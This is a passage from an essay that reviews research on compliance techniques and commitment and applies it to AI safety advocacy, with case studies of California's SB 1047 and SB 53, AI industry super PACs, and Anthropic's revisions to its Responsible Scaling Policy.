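The effect also depends on who makes the second request and how soon. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), Tanya Chartrand, Susan Pinckert and Burger had either the same person or a different one make the second request, either immediately or two days later. When the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than if there had been no first request. Reactance is a plausible explanation, since someone who has just done a favour and immediately hears a larger request can recognise the tactic. This is the closest the technique comes to fitting the stock account, but a two-day delay or a different asker was enough to prevent the drop in agreement.

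Changing the topic seems to weaken the effect without removing it. Residents who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful were almost three times as likely to accept the road-safety sign as residents nobody had visited. Burger's review also found a stronger effect when the second request continued the first and when people carried out the first request instead of only agreeing to it. Telling people they had been helpful strengthened it further.

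People may be more likely to agree to a larger request after trying to meet a small one, even if they fail. In an experiment by Dariusz Dolinski (2000), a young man asked passers-by for directions to a street that did not exist. A little further on, a woman asked each of them to watch a heavy bag while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to help with the directions, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had met only the woman.

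### How large the effect is on average

Women who were asked for the soap interview were more likely to agree to the larger request than women who got no earlier call, with a correlation of about 0.32. For the small road-safety sign, the correlation was about 0.59. Later studies have usually found much smaller correlations.

Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) combined results from 120 experimental groups in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*. They concluded that the effect was real but weak. Nearly half the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Small studies often miss a weak effect, so some of these failures would be expected even if the technique works.

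A year later, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon put the correlation at 0.17, even under the best conditions. On Rosenthal's conversion, that means success rates of 58.5% with a small first request and 41.5% without one. The gap would shrink for the most demanding safety requests, which few companies are likely to accept. If 5% agreed overall, it would be about 7 percentage points. Dillard and his colleagues found that the time between requests made no difference, but offering an incentive for the first request did. In *Effectiveness of Multiple Request Strategies*, Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) found that the technique worked whether the same person or two different people made the requests.

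Dillard and his colleagues also concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, one that benefits other people. Dillard and Jerold Hale tested this in *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques* (1992). People agreed more often when the cause was prosocial, but the type of cause had no detectable effect on how well the technique worked. This experiment was designed to answer the question, whereas the earlier conclusion came from comparing studies that differed in many other ways. Presenting a safety request as a public good probably helps an advocate whether or not the request follows a smaller one.

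The original inventory experiment has not replicated well. Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated it in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013 (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree at all. Few people now would let six strangers search their cupboards because of a telephone call, so these failures may reflect that particular request more than small requests in general. Even so, they are a reason not to expect the original numbers.

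None of the meta-analyses from the 1980s used modern corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over others, so the true average effect may well be below 0.17.

### A test of the need for consistency

The best evidence on whether people change their minds to match what they have done comes from induced compliance experiments, in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose. Researchers usually use these experiments to test Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and look for ways to relieve it. In a typical version, students write in favour of higher tuition fees. Some hear that they are free to refuse, and others are simply told to write. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse become more favourable to higher fees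 because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this test in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, recruiting 4,898 students. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each condition and found an enormous effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Before the main session, most of the students rated their opinion of several university policies. Later, an experimenter told one group to write the essay. The experimenter reminded a second group that writing it was completely up to them, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. A third group freely wrote about other topics that the university might look into.

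Feeling free to choose made no difference to students' support for the policy. On a nine-point scale, those who had written freely averaged 2.60 and those who had been told to write averaged 2.66, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (plausible range −0.10 to 0.04). Both groups were less opposed to the policy than students who had written about something else. Writing the arguments apparently changed students' views a little whether or not they had chosen to do it, perhaps because they had to think of good reasons for a view they disliked.

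Defenders of dissonance theory replied that the students who had no choice had felt too free. On average, these students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of nine, compared with 6.50 for the students who had a choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the no-choice rating had usually been lower in earlier studies, and argued that moderate freedom might have been enough to cause dissonance in both groups. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their minds more.

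In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the original team answered that nine published studies had supported the theory although participants given no choice in those studies had felt even freer. They also noted that the link between feeling free and changing one's mind was only a correlation. Students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write against them and also been less likely to change them. The team's reply lists about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies, nearly all with fewer than 35 people per condition and none with an analysis plan registered in advance.

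The critics are right that the study was not the sharpest possible test, because the less free group felt almost halfway free. But the manipulation produced a large difference in how free people felt, and the theory predicts at least some accompanying difference in attitude. By the standards of this literature, the null result deserves a lot of weight. FORRT's *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* page, part of an index of replication attempts, lists no repeat of the study.

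This result mainly weakens the explanations for the foot-in-the-door technique. Both consistency and self-perception rely heavily on free choice, since a person with no choice has an outside reason for the first yes. If a sense of choice does not change attitudes in a sample this large, the small studies in which payment or a good excuse spoiled the technique look less secure too. However, the test was indirect. The students argued against their own interests, while a resident who displayed a small road-safety sign was supporting something she probably already favoured. The laboratories also measured opinions, not whether anyone agreed to a second request. Rittle's explanation, that people learn from a first yes that saying yes is safe, does not depend on dissonance.

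### When the first good deed is an excuse

Some psychologists expect a first yes to make a second less likely. One version of this is **moral licensing**, or feeling free to do less, or to behave worse, after doing something good. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin had 46 students write a story about themselves using positive words such as "caring" and "generous", negative words, or neutral words. They then invited the students to donate to charity. Those who had used positive words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 in the neutral group.

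Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and colleagues could not reproduce this result in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014). The following year, Blanken, van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.15. That is nearly as large as the best-case estimate for the foot-in-the-door technique, but in the opposite direction.

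Correcting for publication bias shrinks the estimated moral licensing effect considerably. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott estimated it at 0.18 standard deviations with one method and −0.05, effectively zero, with another. The effect may be small, or it may exist only in certain circumstances. The figure for the foot-in-the-door technique is uncorrected, so it would be unfair to compare the two and conclude that commitment has the stronger effect.

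Charities also worry that token support replaces real help. UNICEF advertised in 2013 that if people liked its Facebook page, it would vaccinate "zero children against polio". Charities fear that people who have shown support in public already look good and so have less reason to give money. Commitment theory predicts the opposite, that a public act should bind people more than a private one.

There is little evidence for the charities' fear that token support replaces real help. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza found that people who had shown support in public helped less afterwards than people who had done so in private. In two of their studies, though, public supporters did not help significantly less than people who had shown no support at all. Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein did find in *Substitute or Stepping Stone?* (2015)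 that a token act reduced later support, since people who had been asked to post a comment on a website were less willing to join an action offline. But this result is unusual, and several other experiments found that a token act increased later support, especially for the same cause.

Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, proposed that whether a small act of support leads to a larger one depends on the person's motive. At a Swiss university, they had 184 students imagine either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. A research assistant then offered some of them a badge reading "I support blood donation" before asking for a few hours' help with a campaign. Among students who had imagined helping, the odds of volunteering were about four times as high with the badge as without it, but the badge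 made no clear difference among those who had imagined the interview.

This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the difference in the badge's effect between the two stories was small enough to be chance. In a pilot study, the stories had only slightly changed people's motives. When the researchers combined this experiment with two others, they found that a token act generally increased support when people were thinking about helping, and either reduced it or did nothing when they were thinking about looking good. Also, 68% of the students who had accepted a badge never wore it, so if the badge did make them more willing to volunteer, accepting it was enough.

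### What decides between the two

The most useful thing to look at is probably how much people give up to meet the first request. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Ayelet Gneezy, Alex Imas and colleagues (2012) argued that people learn something about themselves from a good deed only if they gave something up for it. In a laboratory and a field experiment, they found that people tended to keep behaving well after a good deed that required a sacrifice, while one that required none had no such effect and could even lead to licensing. This fits self-perception theory, since an act that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of what a person cares about.

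Motive matters for a similar reason. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a study of employees who helped their co-workers more when they thought it would get them promoted, then cut back after the promotion. They had never been committed to helping, so their early good deeds had no commitment to strengthen. An audience may encourage this behaviour. Amanda Rotella and colleagues concluded in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) that licensing was stronger when other people were watching. Making a promise public therefore doesn't necessarily make it more binding, but publicity doesn't always weaken later support either. In another experiment that Moussaoui and colleagues discuss, people became more willing to volunteer after sharing a charity's video publicly.

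People are also more likely to stop working towards a goal if they think they have made good progress. In *Goals as Excuses or Guides* (2005), Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar asked dieters to mark on a scale how far they were from their ideal weight. Of the dieters whose scale made the gap look small, 85% then chose a chocolate bar over an apple, compared with 58% of those whose scale made the same gap look large. A first act encourages another when people see it as evidence that they care about the goal, but makes them more likely to stop when they think it has nearly achieved the goal.

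This suggests that an advocate should describe a first safety commitment as a beginning and say early on what would come next. Calling it historic may please the person who agreed to it, but it implies that the main work is over. Praising them as someone who takes safety seriously is less risky, because it points to further action.

People learn least about themselves from agreeing to the requests they accept most readily, so a first request that nobody would refuse may have little effect. A more demanding one risks a refusal, which in Snyder and Cunningham's experiment left people less willing than before to agree to another request. The soap interview was somewhere in between, since a third of the women refused it.

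## Does asking for too much first help or hurt?

An advocate can also open with a request so large that it will almost certainly be refused, then make the smaller one that matters. Psychologists call this the **door-in-the-face** technique. If goodwill is a limited stock, the refused request uses some of it up and wins nothing, so the smaller request should do worse than it would have alone.

### The trip to the zoo

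The technique's name comes from *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), which reports three experiments at Arizona State University. A student stopped people on campus and asked them to help take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Some of the people asked had just turned down a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. The researchers used the other groups to rule out simpler explanations.

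| What came before the zoo request | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment | Cologne replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Refusal of the two-year post, same asker | 50.0% | 55.5% | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Description of both, with a choice between them | 25.0% | | | |
| Refusal of the two-year post, different asker | | 10.5% | | |
| Another small request, same asker | | | 33.3% | 29.6% |

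People who heard about the zoo trip and the two-year commitment together and could pick either agreed only half as often as those who had refused the commitment first. So the effect isn't explained by the trip looking easy in comparison. Persistence doesn't explain it either, since two small requests in a row did no better than one. When a different student made the zoo request, agreement fell below the rate with no earlier request, though with about 20 people in each group that drop could be chance.

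Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. They feel they owe it to the person who backed down, which would explain why the large request didn't help when someone else made the smaller one. In 1997, Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figgé proposed instead that people feel guilty about refusing a good cause, and that agreeing to something smaller relieves the guilt.

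The finding has held up better than the household inventory experiment behind foot-in-the-door. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the third experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne. The rates were close to the originals, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found, 51.3% against 37.9%, about one time in thirty. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, compared with 0.21 in the original.

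That is also about the average across the literature. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting agreement (89 comparisons), and of 0.08 between using it and people doing what they had agreed to (53 comparisons). On Rosenthal's conversion, the technique raises agreement from 43% to 57%, but actual behaviour only from 46% to 54%. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found a similar correlation for agreement (0.126), but its correlation for behaviour (0.052) could have been due to chance. For a safety request, the figure for behaviour matters more, because a company may sign a pledge just to get out of an awkward meeting and never carry it out.

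The technique also fails in some cases that the averages don't show. According to UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013), it could reduce agreement among people who think less concretely.

### What the refusal does to goodwill

These results are hard to explain with the stock account. It predicts that people who had just said no to two years of volunteering would be the least likely to go to the zoo, but they were the most likely.

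An advocate of the stock account could reply that people agreed out of obligation, not goodwill, and that the lost goodwill would show at the next request. Cialdini and Karen Ascani (1976) tested something close to this. They asked students to give blood, but first asked some of them to become regular donors for several years, which those students refused. The students who turned up to give blood were then asked to leave a phone number for future donations. Of those who had first refused the larger commitment, 84% agreed, compared with 43% of those who had heard only the small request. Few students turned up, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show no sign that the larger request used up goodwill.

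In Snyder and Cunningham's telephone experiment, refusing one organisation made people less willing to help a different one. Together with the drop in Cialdini's second experiment, this suggests that a large refused request may help the group that made it but hurt the next group that asks.

Timing also limits the technique. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* describes making the smaller request immediately after the refusal, and in the zoo experiments it came within seconds. A legislature takes months to refuse a bill and at least as long to consider another, which gives the people involved time to realize that the first request was a tactic or to decide that the asker is unreasonable.

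### When another group asks for more

In politics, the large request and the small one often come from different groups. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its **radical flank**, and they disagree about whether it helps the moderates by making them look reasonable or discredits the whole movement. Herbert Haines, who introduced the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, found that outside funding for moderate organisations grew as militant ones became prominent. It is hard to separate cause from effect in such histories, because a group may turn radical when its moderate rivals are already succeeding.

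Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this question in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description stayed the same. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars, and it wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one.

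Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they did hurt the group that made them. In the other experiment, on animal rights, support for a group that wanted to end all use of animals for food averaged 2.53 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for one that wanted better conditions on farms.

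The result about demands is the one that bears on safety requests. A campaign that marches peacefully for a halt to AI training has a radical demand but ordinary tactics. This evidence suggests it would lose support without making a group that wants audits more popular. Simpson and his colleagues suspect that the public notices what activists do more than what they say they want.

Even the benefit to moderate groups from radicals' tactics is uncertain. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered experiment on 8,001 French adults, found that reading about blockades or sabotage did not help a moderate group and lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals instead of endorsing them. In *The Radical Flank*,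 Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found that the contrast between the two groups helped the moderates in a British study but mainly hurt the radicals in an American one.

Outside the laboratory, the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites British polls showing that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% just before a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022 to 53.7% just after. The fund backs climate activism, so it has a reason to favour such findings, and other events that month could have moved opinion. In a 2025 review, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, Chamberlain and Madsen found both positive and negative effects and thought negative ones more likely when radicals turn violent.

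Nearly all of this research measures public opinion. A governor or chief executive may react differently, for instance by making a deal with moderates to keep a more radical group out of the negotiations. Survey experiments can't test that, so better evidence would come from a legislature that refused a large safety request and later accepted a smaller one.

### Two bills in California

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The original text required developers to determine that each of their most powerful models lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it, and to be able to shut a model down completely. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) described massive resistance from technology trade groups, which argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Nancy Pelosi, the former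 House Speaker, and other federal politicians from California shared that concern.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic at first asked for amendments. In August 2024 Wiener accepted several, including dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said the state should probably pass it.

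The legislature passed SB 1047 with broad support, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He appointed a group of researchers to advise on what the state should do instead. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 and rewrote it after the group reported in June. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It mainly requires developers to publish a frontier safety framework.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", though Lima-Strong noted that neither had championed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, two trade groups whose members include some of these companies, still asked Newsom to veto it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the law regulated how developers build the technology.

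CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by a Washington think tank, shows how much had gone in the meantime:

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such bar |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used one |
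| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check who their large customers are | No duties |
| Main threshold | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | The same amount of computing, and annual revenue of over $500 million |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | $500 million | Over $1 billion |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

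SB 53 still kept protections for whistleblowers. Among the state bills that CSIS compared, it was the first to name loss of control over a model as a risk that developers must address. Legislators added outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

### Did the first bill help the second?

Nobody can know what would have happened in California if Wiener had started with SB 53. Much else changed between the two signing deadlines. Developers published more safety frameworks, a new president opposed state AI laws, and Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws before dropping the idea. Any account of how SB 1047 affected SB 53 is therefore a judgement about which explanation best fits the evidence.

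SB 1047 may have worked as a door-in-the-face request. Some of the conditions match, since the same senator returned to the same governor with a visibly smaller request on the same subject, and companies that had fought the first bill responded mildly to the second. But the second request came months after the refusal instead of seconds, and Newsom had helped define it by choosing the advisers.

The amendments of August 2024 are a better test of reciprocal concessions, because Wiener made them while the bill was still being debated. They won over Anthropic, which had asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the weakened bill and showed no sign of feeling they owed Wiener a concession in return.

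A second explanation is that the veto only showed which requirements were feasible. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing had become law. SB 53 fits this pattern. The leading developers had already promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the law required them to keep doing something they had agreed to do. By contrast, the vetoed bill's shutdown duty went beyond anything European legislators had considered, and it does not appear in the later bills from Illinois, Michigan or New York.

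Newsom's stated reasons for the veto support the same conclusion. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and an early provision for extending it to smaller developers was dropped. Newsom still signed it, without SB 1047's expensive duties, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the outcome than the scope did.

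This reading favours the interests account and is the best supported of the stories, but it does not show that California had found a fixed limit. Illinois approved a bill in 2026 that requires outside audits, one of the requirements Wiener had to drop. New York removed a similar duty from its law after fierce opposition. What a legislature will accept evidently varies by state and year, so a refusal in one place is poor evidence that a request is hopeless elsewhere.

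The veto also didn't ruin Wiener's standing with the governor, although a strict version of the usual account predicts that it would. It may even have helped, because it led Newsom to commission a public report that Wiener used to write his next bill. We can't know whether a smaller bill in 2024 would have produced the same law a year earlier.

### The opposition that followed

The third story, less comfortable for advocates, is that the industry learned to organise during the fight over SB 1047, so the large request made things harder for everyone who asked for anything afterwards. The main evidence is that in 2025 the industry began funding super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and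 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own committees in the following weeks. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them.

The timing makes SB 1047 a possible cause of the AI industry's super PACs, but not the most likely one. The bill's opponents had defeated it without a super PAC. By the summer of 2025, the industry faced hundreds of new state bills on AI, and the proposed ban on state AI laws had just failed in Congress. It could also copy the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily through super PACs in the 2024 elections and considered the money well spent.

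The campaign spending over Alex Bores is also evidence against blaming the size of the request. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, which CSIS places with SB 53 among the lightest-touch bills. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed campaign finance records for The Intercept and calculated that Leading the Future and its pro-safety rival Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. If a sponsor of a moderate law can attract that much money, asking for less in 2024 would probably not have kept the industry out of elections.

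The AI super PACs did poorly after the primaries. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Sledge described them as changing tactics in the face of a backlash from voters of both parties. Their biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which had spent millions on the other side, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

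In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted crypto and AI money together. The side these committees supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Those nine losses cost $74.7 million, compared with $28.3 million spent on the winning side. Most of that was presumably crypto money, since Sledge found little AI money in contested races. The committees could still advertise a long list of winners because their candidates in safe races all won, as White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

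These losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, a local grievance with little connection to audits or shutdown duties.

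Election results are also a poor measure of deterrence. A state legislator who dropped an audit requirement after watching the Bores primary would not appear in any count of races won and lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true but would do little to reassure the next sponsor. Leading the Future reported $34 million in cash in late October, and it can spend what is left on the next fight over a state bill, whether the bill resembles SB 1047 or SB 53.

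## Do companies and governments hold to earlier commitments as people do?

Companies and governments decide collectively, so dropping a promise need not make any one person feel inconsistent. In Palo Alto, the resident who accepted a small road-safety sign was the same person who answered the door two weeks later. By the time a company gets a second request, the executive who signed the first pledge may have left, and the remaining executives may have opposed it all along. Employees may think of their company as responsible, but the company has no self-image of its own to live up to. Companies also face pressure from competitors and investors, unlike the people who were asked to take young offenders to the zoo.

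Research on **escalation of commitment**, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it, shows how much depends on which individual made the choice. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students decide how much research money to give a division of a company. Students who had picked the division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. Students who learned that someone else had made the bad choice gave it about $9 million.

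Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput looked for the same tendency in 132 California banks over nine years (*Escalation at the Credit Window*, 1997). Banks acknowledged and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. New managers have their own motive for this, since losses they report early count against their predecessors. Either way, the people attached to the loans were largely those who had made them. A safety pledge may likewise weaken when the executive who made it leaves, unless something else keeps the company to it.

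### What else could hold a pledge in place

A pledge can create jobs, and the people in those jobs then have a reason to defend it. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers who made particular staff or committees responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains in the number of women and Black people in management. Training managers to be less biased had much less effect. If safety pledges work similarly, a company that appoints someone to carry out its safety framework is more likely to follow it than one that only publishes it.

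Money already spent on a commitment also helps sustain it, mainly because it makes continuing cheaper. A developer that has built a filter for questions about biological weapons saves little by switching it off, and may even want a law that forces its rivals to build one.

Reversing a public promise can damage a company's reputation. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found in experiments that people thought a company more hypocritical when it promised good behaviour before misbehaving than when it promised afterwards. A company that expects to struggle to keep a promise therefore has a reason to make it vague or not make it at all.

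Breaking a promise can also be illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission treats some broken promises to consumers as deception. It accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to resolve charges that it had violated the resulting settlement. Vague promises carry less legal risk. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US appeals court dismissed an investors' lawsuit over an insurer's statements about its integrity and legal compliance because the statements were too general for an investor to rely on.

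California's SB 53 makes some safety promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It can still withdraw a promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Promises that companies adopt but do not carry out

Companies often adopt a policy without changing what they do, which sociologists call symbolic adoption or decoupling. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades for *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994). Many of the companies announced plans to tie the chief executive's pay to long-term performance, then made little or no use of them. Westphal and Zajac later found that share prices tended to rise after such announcements even when the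 company did not follow through. Investors couldn't easily tell which companies would use their plans, and outsiders reading a safety framework may have the same problem.

A commitment adopted for show can become real. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders had introduced a formal budgeting system largely for show and carried on as before. To keep up appearances, they hired people with the right training, who believed in the system and gradually put it into practice as they gained influence. This is only one agency, but it gives advocates some reason to accept a half-hearted commitment if it comes with staff to carry it out.

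### Governments and their audiences

Leaders who back down from a public commitment may lose support at home. Political scientists call this an **audience cost**, and usually study it with military threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz described a foreign invasion to 1,127 American adults. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to intervene but then stayed out. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

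A good excuse can remove much of this penalty. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that people were far more forgiving when the president said that new information had changed the situation. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard reviewed real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and doubted that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They argued that leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is right than whether it is consistent. AI safety is less prominent than war for most voters, so a government that quietly drops a safety pledge probably loses even less support.

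Governments keep many of their promises to voters. Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues checked more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017). Parties that governed alone kept more of their pledges than parties that shared power. A party that sincerely promises a safety law may therefore fail to deliver it if its coalition partner objects.

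When a government or company keeps a commitment, that does not prove the commitment changed its behaviour. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that had accepted a treaty obligation not to restrict currency payments mostly honoured it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that most of this apparent effect arose because governments already likely to comply were more willing to join. The same could be true of companies that sign safety pledges and keep them.

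### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

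In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose catastrophic risks "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless development were about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but smaller requirements had already changed. In 2024, Anthropic completed one set of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed testing was worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it changed that level's security standard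 so that it no longer had to cover threats from sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what every developer should do to keep catastrophic risks low, then adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether Anthropic must delay its most capable models now depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
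|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all such rivals have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A close rival with weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the situation in which a pause would be hardest for Anthropic, and the 2023 promise had covered it. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it should.

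Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. Tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company alone, since the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considered the highest level of security "currently not possible" without government help. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, as reported by Firstpost.

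The argument about competition has some force, because if only the most careful developer stops, the others may overtake it. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that its rivals might be less careful, which is why it wrote the footnote. The main change since then was that it had less hope that governments would be helping by the time the strictest safeguards were needed. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had been tested.

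Anthropic said it could instead have defined the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet. That would have been symbolic adoption, because the promise would have stayed on paper but no longer required much. Reversing the promise openly is more honest, and at least lets outsiders see what they have lost.

Some insiders defended the change as more flexible. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase means restraining yourself now because you expect to want to get loose later, so the board member came close to conceding that the old promise was meant to be binding.

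Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some now considered all such pledges worthless, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Advocates have less reason to ask for a pledge if they expect the company to withdraw it, so one developer's reversal can lower the value of other developers' promises.

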